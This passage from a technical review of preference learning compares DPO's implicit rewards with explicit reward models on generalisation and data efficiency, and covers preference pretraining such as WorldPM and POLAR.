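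By contrast, implicit rewards often did better when the subject changed. When trained on chat, they were 22 points more accurate than explicit rewards on RewardBench's maths problems and 8 points more accurate on code, though the two tied on RewardMATH. When trained on maths, implicit rewards were 14 points more accurate on code. Maths-trained rewards of both kinds scored below 50% on chat, so neither was useful there. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation for the implicit rewards' advantage on new subjects to future work.

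### Other explanations for the gap

Implicit rewards also use the hidden state at every token, whereas an explicit reward model normally uses only the last one. The intermediate states might be misleading because they represent an unfinished response. Razin and colleagues tested this by training an explicit reward model on the average of a response's hidden states. They also trained an implicit reward without a reference policy. Neither change altered the overall pattern with Llama 3.1 8B.

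The result for the reference policy is compatible with an experiment by Swamy and colleagues, in which removing the reference policy improved the token-by-token reward but still left it worse than the ordinary reward model.

Razin and colleagues also dispute the idea that implicit rewards are less accurate because they have to learn to generate good responses. An implicit reward depends only on relative changes in probability, so it can rank answers correctly even if the policy rarely produces the right one. In an experiment on a graph problem, implicit rewards learned to recognise correct solutions almost perfectly while their policies generated none. The difficulty of generation may still explain why DPO policies write worse responses, but it doesn't by itself explain why their rewards are less accurate.

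The linear head isn't essential to the explicit reward model's advantage. Razin and colleagues tried a version without it, where the reward is the probability that the language model replies "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. After chat training, this version was 71.4% accurate on UltraFeedback, compared with 64.6% for the implicit reward, and it too was more robust to rewording.

### Why the studies disagree

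Lin and colleagues found the two rewards about equally accurate on familiar data, whereas Razin and colleagues later found a gap of almost 11 points on UltraFeedback. Averaging over datasets explains only part of the difference. On UltraFeedback alone, Lin and colleagues' explicit reward models were ahead by 2.7 points with Gemma 2B and 2.6 points with Gemma 7B, and the two rewards tied with Mistral 7B.

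The amount of training data is a likely reason. Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, while Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs. If an implicit reward learns about specific words, a larger dataset should help it, because fewer of the words in a new response will be unfamiliar.

The studies also trained their rewards differently. Razin and colleagues used the same learning rate for both rewards and made five passes through the data, by which point both ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly. Lin and colleagues chose each reward's settings by its accuracy on held-out data and stopped after one pass for the explicit reward model and two for DPO, which would have limited overfitting. Razin and colleagues saw the same pattern with other learning rates and values of $\beta$, so the learning rate and $\beta$ are unlikely to account for the whole difference.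 Neither study varied the number of pairs while keeping everything else fixed.

Swamy and colleagues still found the gap with a dataset of similar size, but they measured the likelihood of the held-out labels, which also depends on how confident each prediction is. Two rewards can rank the same pairs correctly and still differ in likelihood if one is overconfident when it is wrong.

Results on new subjects also conflict. Lin and colleagues tested their Gemma 2B rewards on RewardBench's reasoning category, which consists of maths and code problems. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward model scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%, the reverse of what Razin and colleagues found. After training on Chatbot Arena, the explicit reward model scored 62.0% and the implicit reward 73.6%. Changing the training data moved the explicit reward model's accuracy by 21 points and the implicit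 reward's by about 2. An implicit reward may well be more accurate on unfamiliar subjects when preference data is scarce or narrow, but not with all training data.

### Tests in 2026

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user wants. They took 1,097 requests, had language models write four answers to each in different styles, and then wrote a more specific prompt to suit each answer. In one set of answers defining armed robbery, the short, formal answer suits a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, while the casual one suits a prompt asking for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop.

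The benchmark included an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from the Tülu 3 family, both built on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The explicit reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, and the DPO policy's implicit reward ranked 55.4% correctly. At picking the right answer out of four, they scored 39.3% and 31.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. The explicit reward model led in all four categories: chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Zhou and Li evaluated existing models instead of training their own, so differences in training could have contributed to the gap. The best reward model in their main results picked the right answer only 49% of the time.

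In their October 2026 overview, Zeng and colleagues still say that the explicit reward model generalises in a way that helps when the policy's outputs differ from the preference data. Their evidence is a comparison of PPO and DPO policies, which tests the rewards only indirectly.

The controlled comparisons all used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The gap may shrink as models get larger. On unfamiliar datasets, Lin and colleagues found a gap of 3.7 points for Gemma 2B and 1.4 for Gemma 7B, but two sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend.

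### Repairing the implicit reward

Some changes to DPO improve the policy's responses but make its implicit reward less accurate. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compares several variants on UltraFeedback and on two datasets not used to train them. Two of the variants, DPO+SFT and DPOP, add a loss term that discourages lowering the probability of the preferred response. Their implicit rewards lost more accuracy than those of the other methods.

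According to *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), the implicit reward's scores for individual tokens can fit the training data well but often generalise poorly, because dividing one final outcome among many tokens produces a noisy signal.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the usual loss, which constrains a solution's total reward but not how that total is divided within the solution. Suppose a correct four-step solution should have a total reward of 2. Giving each step 0.5 satisfies the loss, but so does giving the whole 2 to a formatting habit that is common in correct solutions. Training on complete solutions can't distinguish the two because the total is the same.

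Their remedy keeps the log-ratio but trains it on unfinished solutions as well. After each token $t$, they compute the average implicit reward per token so far,

$$\bar v(t) = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

Training pushes this average above a fixed margin at every point in a solution that reaches the right answer, and below the negative of that margin at every point in one that doesn't. A correct early step can therefore get a bad label when a later mistake makes the answer wrong. Over many solutions, though, steps that usually lead to right answers get higher scores than steps that usually don't.

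On Qwen3 0.6B, this method raised the F1 score from 27.8 with a DPO reward to 39.1 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate errors in mathematical reasoning. Accuracy in best-of-n selection rose less, from 25.1% to 28.1%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the problem is what developers train the log-ratio to represent, not the log-ratio itself. Their method learns from answers that a program can mark right or wrong, so it doesn't directly fix a reward trained on human preferences. It also needs fresh solutions as the policy improves, because the chance of finishing a partial solution correctly depends on the policy finishing it.

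## How many comparisons each route needs

If an explicit reward model generalises better from the same comparisons, it should also reach a given accuracy with fewer of them. Human labels are expensive, so this would matter to a developer even if DPO caught up with more comparisons. Theorists have proved that the reward-model route can need far less data than DPO, but only under conditions that ordinary training doesn't meet. Other conditions favour DPO.

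### A reward that depends on a few features

Shi and colleagues proved their result for a task in which every response is two tokens long. The network describes each token with $d$ numbers, called features, and both the reward model and the policy score a token by a weighted sum of its features. The true reward for the first token is *sparse*, meaning that only $k$ of its $d$ weights are nonzero, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$.

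They measure how well a learned reward $\hat r$ reproduces the true difference in reward between the two responses in each training pair:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(r^*(y_w^{(i)}) - r^*(y_l^{(i)})\big) - \big(\hat r(y_w^{(i)}) - \hat r(y_l^{(i)})\big)\Big]^2.$$

An error of 0.01 means a typical difference is off by 0.1. If the true difference is 1, people prefer the better response 73% of the time, and a learned difference of 1.1 would predict 75%.

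With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is of order $d/n$, because it has to estimate all $d$ weights. A training procedure that exploits the sparsity can reduce the reward model's error to about $k \log d / n$, because only $k$ of the weights are nonzero. The $\log d$ factor comes from having to find out which ones they are.

If 10 of 10,000 features matter and the developer wants an error of 0.01, DPO needs about $10{,}000/0.01 = 1{,}000{,}000$ comparisons. The reward model needs about $10 \times 9.21/0.01$, or 9,200. These figures ignore constant factors, which could differ between the two methods.

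The hundredfold saving depends on how the developer fits the reward model. The table shows the theoretical guarantees for several procedures, again without constants.

| Procedure | Guaranteed error | Comparisons for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $d/n$ | 1,000,000 |
| Reward model, ordinary maximum likelihood | $d/n$ | 1,000,000 |
| Reward model, best set of $k$ features | $k\log d/n$ | 9,200 |
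| Reward model, penalty on large weights | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 921,000 |

Finding the best set of 10 features out of 10,000 could mean checking about $3 \times 10^{33}$ sets, which no computer could do. The penalty is a practical substitute that adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, which pushes unhelpful weights to zero. In this example, its guarantee is barely better than DPO's. Developers normally use ordinary maximum likelihood, whose general guarantee is no better than DPO's.

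A million comparisons are enough for DPO in this example, but Shi and colleagues' proof that DPO cannot beat $d/n$ applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, which here means 100 million. With that many comparisons, the penalty's guarantee is weaker than $d/n$, so the theorem establishes an advantage over DPO only for the exhaustive search, not for the practical procedure.

A second theorem extends the result to the policies. With 100 million comparisons, RLHF with the exhaustive search falls short of the optimal policy's value by at most about 0.1, while DPO falls short by at least about 1.

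### Why DPO loses the sparsity

With one-token responses, the reward model and the policy would need the same weights, and neither method would have an advantage. A difference appears once responses have a second token, because the policy's score for the first token has to depend on what is likely to follow.

In a small version of the construction, the first token has four features and $\beta = 1$. Readers' direct opinion of that token depends only on feature 1. The second token gets a bonus, part of which depends on all four features of the first token.

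| Feature of the first token | Weight in the direct reward | Effect on the later bonus | Weight that the policy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The reward model can add the bonus when it scores the second token. Shi and colleagues designed the second token's features so that one of them contains the whole bonus, and the reward model needs only a single weight to count it. The reward model's weights for the first token therefore stay sparse.

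The policy can't do the same, because its probabilities for the second token must add up to 1 whatever the first token was. If the first token adds the same amount $c$ to the score $s(b)$ of every possible second token $b$, the extra amount cancels:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,e^{s(b)+c}}{\sum_{b'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(b')\,e^{s(b')+c}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,e^{s(b)}}{\sum_{b'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(b')\,e^{s(b')}}.$$

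The policy can express this part of the reward only by making the first token more or less likely. Its weights for the first token are then the sums in the last column, none of which is zero. With 10,000 features, DPO might have to learn 10,000 non-zero weights, even though people's direct preferences depend on only ten of them.

Shi and colleagues call this the "curse of value function". An implicit reward's token scores make it useful for judging partial answers, but they also mix the reward with the reference policy's behavior, and the mixture can be much more complicated than the reward. The researchers expect the same in longer responses, although their theorems cover only two tokens.

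*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* proposes a remedy that fits this explanation. It reports that DPO's objective takes more model capacity to fit, and that large vocabularies with many rare tokens make learning inefficient. Removing the log-softmax, the step that turns raw token scores into log-probabilities, improved the implicit reward. In the two-token construction, this would stop the bonus from cancelling, so the sum of raw scores could be as simple as the explicit reward. But the policy generates text from log-probabilities, not raw scores, so improving the implicit reward this way doesn't automatically improve the policy.

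### How closely the construction resembles language

Shi and colleagues deliberately use an artificial construction to make a proof possible. They choose features that destroy the sparsity and assume that the second token in every labelled response is a copy of the first. The proof therefore doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary text.

The figure of 10,000 features is realistic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu and colleagues, lists hidden states ranging from 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3. Ten relevant features is much less realistic. Shi and colleagues cite Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), who kept a pretrained reward model's features fixed and found that an effective reward used 4.2% to 7.5% of them, which would be 420 to 750 out of 10,000.

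With those numbers, the formula gives 387,000 to 691,000 comparisons for the reward model, against the same 1,000,000 for DPO. The reward model's advantage shrinks from a factor of about 109 to between 1.4 and 2.6, and even this assumes the exhaustive search. The calculation also leaves out that real training changes the features as well as the weights. The relevant information might then end up in far fewer features, or the distinction between features and weights might stop being useful.

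Shi and colleagues also compared explicit and implicit rewards on GPT-2 Large. They trained on samples of 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from the SafeRLHF family of datasets, labelled either for which response was better overall or for which was safer. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same fine-tuned model, with the same training settings, and both ranked at least 85% of their training pairs correctly. As the number of comparisons fell, the explicit reward model outperformed the DPO policy's implicit reward on both kinds of label.

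This is direct evidence that explicit reward models can learn more from small datasets, but weaker evidence that sparsity is the reason. If implicit rewards rely on particular words, the pattern would be similar, because a smaller dataset leaves more words unseen. The experiment compared rewards rather than responses, so it can't show how many extra comparisons a DPO policy would need to write equally good responses.

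### When DPO may need fewer comparisons

An earlier analysis gives DPO the advantage in some conditions. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of $d_R$ features and policies whose log-probabilities depend on weighted sums of $d_P$ features. They measured how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy possible when there is no KL penalty. Apart from a loss that the penalty itself causes, they found

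$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

DPO's loss falls faster as data accumulates. With 100 times as many comparisons, its bound shrinks by a factor of 100, while RLHF's shrinks by only a factor of 10. But DPO's bound starts higher when $\beta$ is small, and it grows with the number of policy features. The bounds below are for 10,000 features of each kind and $\beta = 0.1$.

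| Comparisons | RLHF bound | DPO bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better when there are fewer comparisons than features, which they say is usual for large language models, and that DPO does better when comparisons greatly outnumber features. But rewards in their analysis lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 1. With fewer comparisons than features, both bounds are above 1 in the table's setting, so they don't show which policy is better.

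Whether comparisons are scarcer than features depends on what counts as a feature. They are scarcer if every trainable weight counts, because a language model has far more weights than any preference dataset has pairs. But if features are the entries of a hidden state, the 60,908 pairs used from UltraFeedback outnumber them in every model Liu and colleagues list.

The speed at which DPO's bound falls may also be misleading. When the reward model and the policy use the same features and the same $\beta$, both routes fit the same weights to the same labels and produce the same policy, so any difference between the two bounds must come from the analysis. The equivalence theorem of Swamy and colleagues covers this case, and Shi and colleagues also find no difference in the data needed.

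Choosing $\beta$ separately for each method removes most of the difference in how fast their losses shrink. RLHF can use a value close to zero to reduce the loss from the KL penalty, but DPO can't because $\beta$ is in the denominator of its bound. The best $\beta$ for DPO is of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and so is the resulting bound. Both losses then shrink at the same rate, and only the numbers of features differ. If the reward has 1,000 features and the policy 10,000, reaching a loss of 0.1 takes about 100,000 comparisons with RLHF and 1,000,000 with DPO.

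Nika and colleagues think such a difference is more likely in tasks with many successive decisions than in those with a single choice. They extended their bounds to sequential tasks in which each action leads to a predictable next state, such as adding tokens to a text. In these tasks, the reward for the finished result can stay simple while the choices that lead to it become complicated. Shi and colleagues' two-token proof rests on the same intuition.

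DPO has a clearer advantage when no available reward model can represent what people want. If the closest one is wrong by up to 0.05 on some responses, the resulting policy can lose up to another 0.1 in value, and collecting more comparisons won't reduce this part of the bound. In DPO, lowering $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ can shrink the corresponding loss, provided the policy can come close enough to the right behaviour. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' result for a weak reward model and an adequate policy, and adds that a larger dataset wouldn't remove RLHF's disadvantage.

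### A simple judge and a complicated writer

Neither analysis explains why ordinary reward-model training would exploit a simple reward when developers rarely design it to look for one. Swamy and colleagues suggest that neural networks exploit simple rewards by default.

The argument starts with tasks in which judging is simpler than producing. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A policy has to know which way to turn at every junction, so specifying it completely takes many more examples. Similarly, a reader may fairly easily notice that a summary has left out the main point, while a writer has to choose every word to convey it.

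In textbook theory, the number of examples a model needs depends on how many functions it can represent. This gives the reward model no advantage in Swamy and colleagues' experiments, because they built it and the policy from the same network to match the two sets of functions as closely as possible. They therefore add a second condition, which relies on the tendency of large networks trained by gradient descent to find simple functions that fit the data, often with no more examples than a smaller network would need. If this holds for reward models, a modest number of comparisons will produce a simple reward function even though the network could represent a complicated one.

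Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that the reward model scores highest. That policy may be complicated, but the whole procedure considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. DPO searches among all the policies that the network can represent, including many that fit the labels but are not optimal for any simple reward model.

Swamy and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ be a set of simple reward functions and $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ the policies that are optimal for them. Under idealised conditions, RLHF with a reward from $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ gives

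$$\hat\pi_{\text{RLHF}} = \underset{\pi \in \Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})}{\arg\min}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{data} \,\|\, P_{\pi}\big),$$

where $P_\pi$ is the preference model that the policy's implicit reward defines. In words, RLHF picks the policy that best explains the labels from the smaller set, whereas direct training picks it from all policies. The theorem requires that the policy network can represent the optimum for the learned reward, and that reinforcement learning finds it.

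If a developer could restrict DPO to the same smaller set, it would reach the same policy without reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues know of no way to do this without first training a reward model. The theorem also assumes that the learned reward is simple, and there is only indirect evidence that real reward models are simple in the required sense. For example, reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't take much capacity.

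### Removing the advantage of judging

If the hypothesis is right, a reward model should stop helping when writing a response becomes about as easy as judging one. Swamy and colleagues tried to create this condition in two ways, both using online DPO, as in their main experiment.

The first experiment made summaries easier to write by limiting them to two words, less than a tenth of the usual maximum length, so a policy needed almost no planning. GPT-4o produced pairs of these summaries, labelled the better one in each pair and later judged the results. Swamy and colleagues trained a DPO policy and a reward model on the pairs. An extra round of training with the reward model then raised the policy's win rate by only about 1 percentage point.

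The small gain fits the hypothesis, but besides being easier to write, two-word summaries vary less, so there may be less for any method to improve. The result is also some evidence against the rival explanation that implicit rewards depend too much on particular words. That problem can arise even with one-word responses, so if it were the main cause, some of the reward model's advantage should have remained. But the advantage might still have disappeared if the training pairs already contained most of the useful two-word answers.

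The second test made the judging harder. Swamy and colleagues replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference summary. To score a summary exactly, a judge has to know the reference summary for that post. A judge who knows it can also write a perfect summary by copying it, so judging is no longer simpler than writing. The researchers labelled samples from the policy with ROUGE-L, trained both models on the labels and evaluated the new policies with ROUGE-L too.

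This time the extra round with the reward model brought no improvement. A second pass of ordinary DPO over the original pairs raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't already reached the limit. The hypothesis predicts this result, but so does almost any other explanation. A reward model can't infer the wording of a reference summary it has never seen, and a policy learns little from inaccurate scores on new responses. The test confirms that a reward model needs a learnable reward to be useful, but it doesn't show that reward models help on other tasks by reducing the search, as the hypothesis proposes.

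### The gap at different dataset sizes

A difference in data efficiency should disappear as the number of comparisons grows. With unlimited comparisons covering every choice, DPO would learn the right policy directly, and even a perfect reward model could not improve it. But in Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points at every dataset size they tried.

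They don't think the constant gap counts against the hypothesis, because a reward model trained on more data can become more complicated and still be simpler than the policy it implies. On this reading, even 92,900 comparisons are far too few to determine how to write a good summary, so the two routes would meet only with more data than was available. That is possible, but then the experiment didn't observe the convergence that would distinguish a shortage of data from a lasting disadvantage of DPO.

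The number of comparisons DPO would need to close a gap in win rate depends on both the size of the gap and how quickly DPO improves with more data. Suppose DPO trails by 10 points. If its win rate rose by 5 points each time the dataset doubled, it would need about four times as much data to catch up. If each doubling added only 2 points, it would need about 32 times as much, and if its win rate had levelled off, no amount of similar data would be enough.

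Part of the gap probably came from the human dataset's use of summaries by other models. A developer might therefore gain more from labelling a few thousand of the policy's own responses than from doubling a dataset of other models' responses.

Swamy and colleagues predict that the reward model's advantage will grow in tasks that require longer planning, such as extended conversations and work by AI agents. Testing this would be a stronger check on the hypothesis than shortening the summaries, because it would cover where the gap increases as well as where it vanishes.

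### Recognising an answer without being able to write it

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* attributes DPO's weaker generalisation to the difficulty of learning to write good responses. Razin and colleagues dispute this explanation, and prove that a policy can judge answers perfectly and still almost never write a correct one.

The proof uses the fact that an implicit reward depends only on changes in probability. Let $p$ be the reference policy's total probability of giving a correct response. Multiply the probability of each correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leave the others alone, and rescale everything so that the probabilities add up to 1. The implicit reward of every correct response is now exactly $\delta$ higher than that of every incorrect one, so the policy ranks all pairs correctly. Yet its total probability of giving a correct response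 has grown only to

$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le p\, e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

For example, suppose the reference policy answers correctly once in a trillion attempts. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward difference of 1 between correct and incorrect answers, the new policy is about 22,000 times as likely to be correct, which is still only one attempt in 45 million. Its implicit reward would rank every correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the policy almost never produces a correct answer.

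This proves that such a policy exists, but not that DPO training would find one. Razin and colleagues therefore tried finding Hamiltonian cycles, a problem in which checking an answer is believed to be much easier than producing one. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is simple because you only have to confirm that each step follows an existing link. Finding a route can be very hard, and computer scientists know no efficient method that works for every network.

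Each prompt described a network with at least one such cycle. The preferred response listed the network's points in an order that formed one, and the rejected response listed them in an order that didn't. Razin and colleagues trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on these pairs, starting from the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Measure | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
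|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | Not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one at judging new routes, although its policy never produced a correct cycle for any network in the training or test data. This refutes the claim that a policy must learn to generate good answers before its implicit reward can judge them accurately. It also counts against Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis as an explanation of why an implicit reward predicted held-out human comparisons less accurately than an ordinary reward model.

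Shi and colleagues' claim about data hasn't been refuted, because it concerns how many comparisons training needs to find an accurate implicit reward. Showing that such a reward exists doesn't establish that number, and neither does high accuracy at one dataset size on one synthetic task.

The main part of Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis also remains open, because it is about the quality of the policy. If anything, the experiment is an extreme example of what they describe, since the comparisons were enough to train a nearly perfect judge but didn't get the policy to produce a single correct answer. But Razin and colleagues didn't test whether reinforcement learning with the explicit reward model would have done better. It might not have, because a reward model can only reinforce correct responses that the policy writes, and this policy wrote none. A fairer test would use problems that the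 starting policy solves occasionally, give both routes the same comparisons, and count how many correct answers each resulting policy produces.

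## What a reward model trained on other data adds

In most of the experiments so far, the reward model and DPO learned from the same comparisons, so the reward model could only help by making better use of them. A reward model trained earlier on other comparisons may also contain information that the developer's own pairs lack. This is possible even if a reward model can't add information to its training data, because that data includes more than the tuning set. How much the reward model adds depends on whether other people's judgements of other texts apply to the task at hand, and on how much of that information the policy learns.

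### Preference-model pretraining

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted reward models that needed fewer expensive human labels, so in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* they added a training stage called *preference model pre-training*. After ordinary pretraining on raw text, and before fitting any purpose-made human comparisons, they trained the model on public data in which people had already judged texts for other reasons. Users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange vote on answers, and Reddit users vote on posts. Wikipedia editors quickly revert vandalism, which gives pairs of a good and a bad version of the same passage.

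They tried it on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each one on small datasets. One dataset contained human comparisons of summaries, and the others tested common-sense text completion and ethical judgement. With either 500 or 5,000 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage made the large models clearly more accurate. It often raised their accuracy at the end of fine-tuning too.

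Askell and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to the reward model's accuracy. They reasoned that a policy can learn to do well only what its reward model can recognise as good. Later work suggests that the relationship between accuracy and improvement is less simple.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea on a much larger scale in *WorldPM*. They first compared three forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs of answers from each, treating the answer with more net upvotes as the winner. On RewardBench, the model trained on Stack Exchange scored 84.4%, against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Training on Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, although most of RewardBench is unrelated to mathematics. Some of what people like about a good answer evidently carries over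 between subjects.

They then collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them for one epoch, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. All three models got steadily better at spotting answers with planted errors and well-written answers that were off topic. On questions with a definite right answer, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned nothing that transferred, the 7-billion model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the 72-billion model improved on all of them.

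The training curves suggest why so much data helps. Early on, the model was 82% accurate on pairs where the longer answer had won but only 57% accurate where the shorter one had, because it had mostly learned that people vote for long answers. Accuracy on the first kind of pair then stayed about level, while accuracy on the second kept rising as the model found features that could explain both. A reward model trained on only a few thousand comparisons may never learn to rely on much besides length, and a policy trained against it would learn to be long-winded.

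To measure how many human labels this saves, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on three preference datasets, starting from either an ordinary language model or WorldPM. The table shows how many points WorldPM added. The first two columns of results average 18 tests of reward-model accuracy. The others give scores for answers chosen by best-of-64 selection on Arena Hard and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks judged by a language model, after corrections for length or style.

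| Human comparisons | Accuracy, 7B | Accuracy, 72B | Arena Hard, 7B | Arena Hard, 72B | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000) | +2.6 | +3.3 | +5.2 | +2.1 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | +1.2 | +1.4 | +4.2 | +1.9 | +1.7 | +3.0 |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | +1.3 | +0.3 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +0.1 | −1.4 |

(Wang and colleagues report larger gains because they give relative percentages. An increase from 60.75% to 69.30% on code problems appears as 14%.)

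Developers benefit most from someone else's pretraining when they have few human comparisons, and there is almost no benefit with 800,000 of them. At 72 billion parameters, the reward model trained on WorldPM's forum data and 7,000 human comparisons averaged 81.3% on the accuracy tests. Without the forum data, the average was 79.6% after 100,000 comparisons and 82.0% after 800,000. The three comparison datasets differ in quality as well as size, so these results don't show exactly how many human comparisons the forum data can replace.

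### What votes don't teach

As the models trained on more forum data, they soon stopped getting more accurate at predicting the open-ended preferences of Chatbot Arena users, paid annotators and GPT-4, and sometimes their loss rose. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to style, because WorldPM came to favour shorter answers as training went on, while many annotators and AI judges like long, heavily formatted ones. When the 72-billion-parameter model selected answers without fine-tuning, its results on AlpacaEval peaked after 600,000 training pairs. But its results on Arena Hard, whose instructions call for concise answers, kept improving until about 10 million.

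Which judge is right depends on what the developer wants. For a developer who wants detailed answers, a reward model that scores short ones higher is a poor choice, however many votes it was trained on.

Preference pretraining helps most with judgements of correctness, but developers can often check mathematics and code with a program. Wang and colleagues say such checks have greatly reduced the need for reward models in those areas. They consider reward models indispensable for subjective qualities, where their pretraining helped least. For those qualities, they put more hope in better annotation than in more data.

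Data curation can matter more than model size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a set of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. People carefully checked and labelled some of the data, and language models followed their guidance to judge the rest. The paper reports eight reward models trained on this data, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On average over seven benchmarks, the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model, which is roughly forty times larger.

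### Learning to tell models apart

Even forum votes are limited in number. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, pretrained a reward model called POLAR without any judgements of quality. They had a large collection of language models continue pieces of text and trained POLAR to recognise which continuations came from the same model. POLAR reads a prompt $x$, a reference response and a candidate response. If one model wrote $y_1$ and $y_2$ and a different model wrote $z$, the loss is

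$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x, y_1, y_2) - r(x, y_1, z)\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with "written by the same model as the reference" in place of "preferred". The 7-billion-parameter version used 3.6 trillion tokens of training data, and its pretraining took about a week on 912 GPUs.

For a second training stage, annotators ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts, and POLAR was trained to score the second-best response above the worst, with the best as the reference. This stage raised the smaller POLAR's accuracy on a test of human preferences from 66.3% after pretraining alone to 74.0%.

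After training, a high score means roughly that the writer of the reference might have given the same response. Dou and colleagues illustrate this by asking how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", with a reference that answers three. A correct answer worded differently scored −1.3. A wrong answer that copied the reference's wording scored −9.5, so POLAR isn't just matching words. But a correct answer that first counted through the letters scored −6.5, presumably because the reference showed no working.

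POLAR needs a reference response for every prompt, so it can't simply replace an ordinary reward model. For reinforcement learning, Dou and colleagues took references for 1.25 million prompts from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. These references also contain a lot of outside information, which any comparison between POLAR and ordinary reward models has to account for.

### How much reaches the policy

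Wang and colleagues tested WorldPM in reinforcement learning by training two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the same in-house comparisons, one starting from WorldPM and one not. They used each to tune the reasoning model QwQ-32B with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. On their in-house tests, the policy tuned with the WorldPM-based reward model scored higher than the other policy by 7.9 points on code, 5.0 on following instructions, 4.6 on creative writing, 2.3 on mathematics and 1.1 on open questions. It was also 2.1 points ahead on Arena Hard and level on AlpacaEval.

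This is good evidence that information from outside comparisons can reach a policy, since the only intended difference was what the reward model had learned beforehand. But it comes from one policy, and mostly from tests that only the company can run. Their summary puts the in-house gains at 4% to 8%, which fits three of the five tests.

In a broader comparison, Dou and colleagues used PPO to tune four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, against each of seven reward models, and tested the resulting policies on 20 benchmarks. The last column averages the four policies' overall scores.

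| Reward model | What it learned from | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policies) | – | 55.8 |
| InternLM2-Reward 7B | Over 2.4 million preference samples | 56.3 |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | The same | 56.8 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B (first version) | 80,000 curated pairs | 57.6 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B (first version) | The same | 58.1 |
| WorldPM 72B | 15 million forum pairs, then 100,000 from UltraFeedback | 59.0 |
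| POLAR 1.8B | Model-written text, then 150,000 human rankings | 61.1 |
| POLAR 7B | The same | 62.7 |

Using the five ordinary reward models off the shelf, with no new comparisons, improved the policies by between 0.5 and 3.2 points. Making the reward model about three times larger added half a point in both families. The two Skywork models were trained on a thirtieth as much data as the two InternLM2 models and did better, but they also started from different language models.

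Tuning against a borrowed reward model can make a model much worse at one task even as its average score rises. When Dou and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B against the smaller InternLM2 reward model, Llama's overall score rose slightly, from 47.4 to 48.1, but its coding score fell from 70.7 to 59.2. A developer who uses someone else's reward model also takes on its weaknesses, and may not know what they are.

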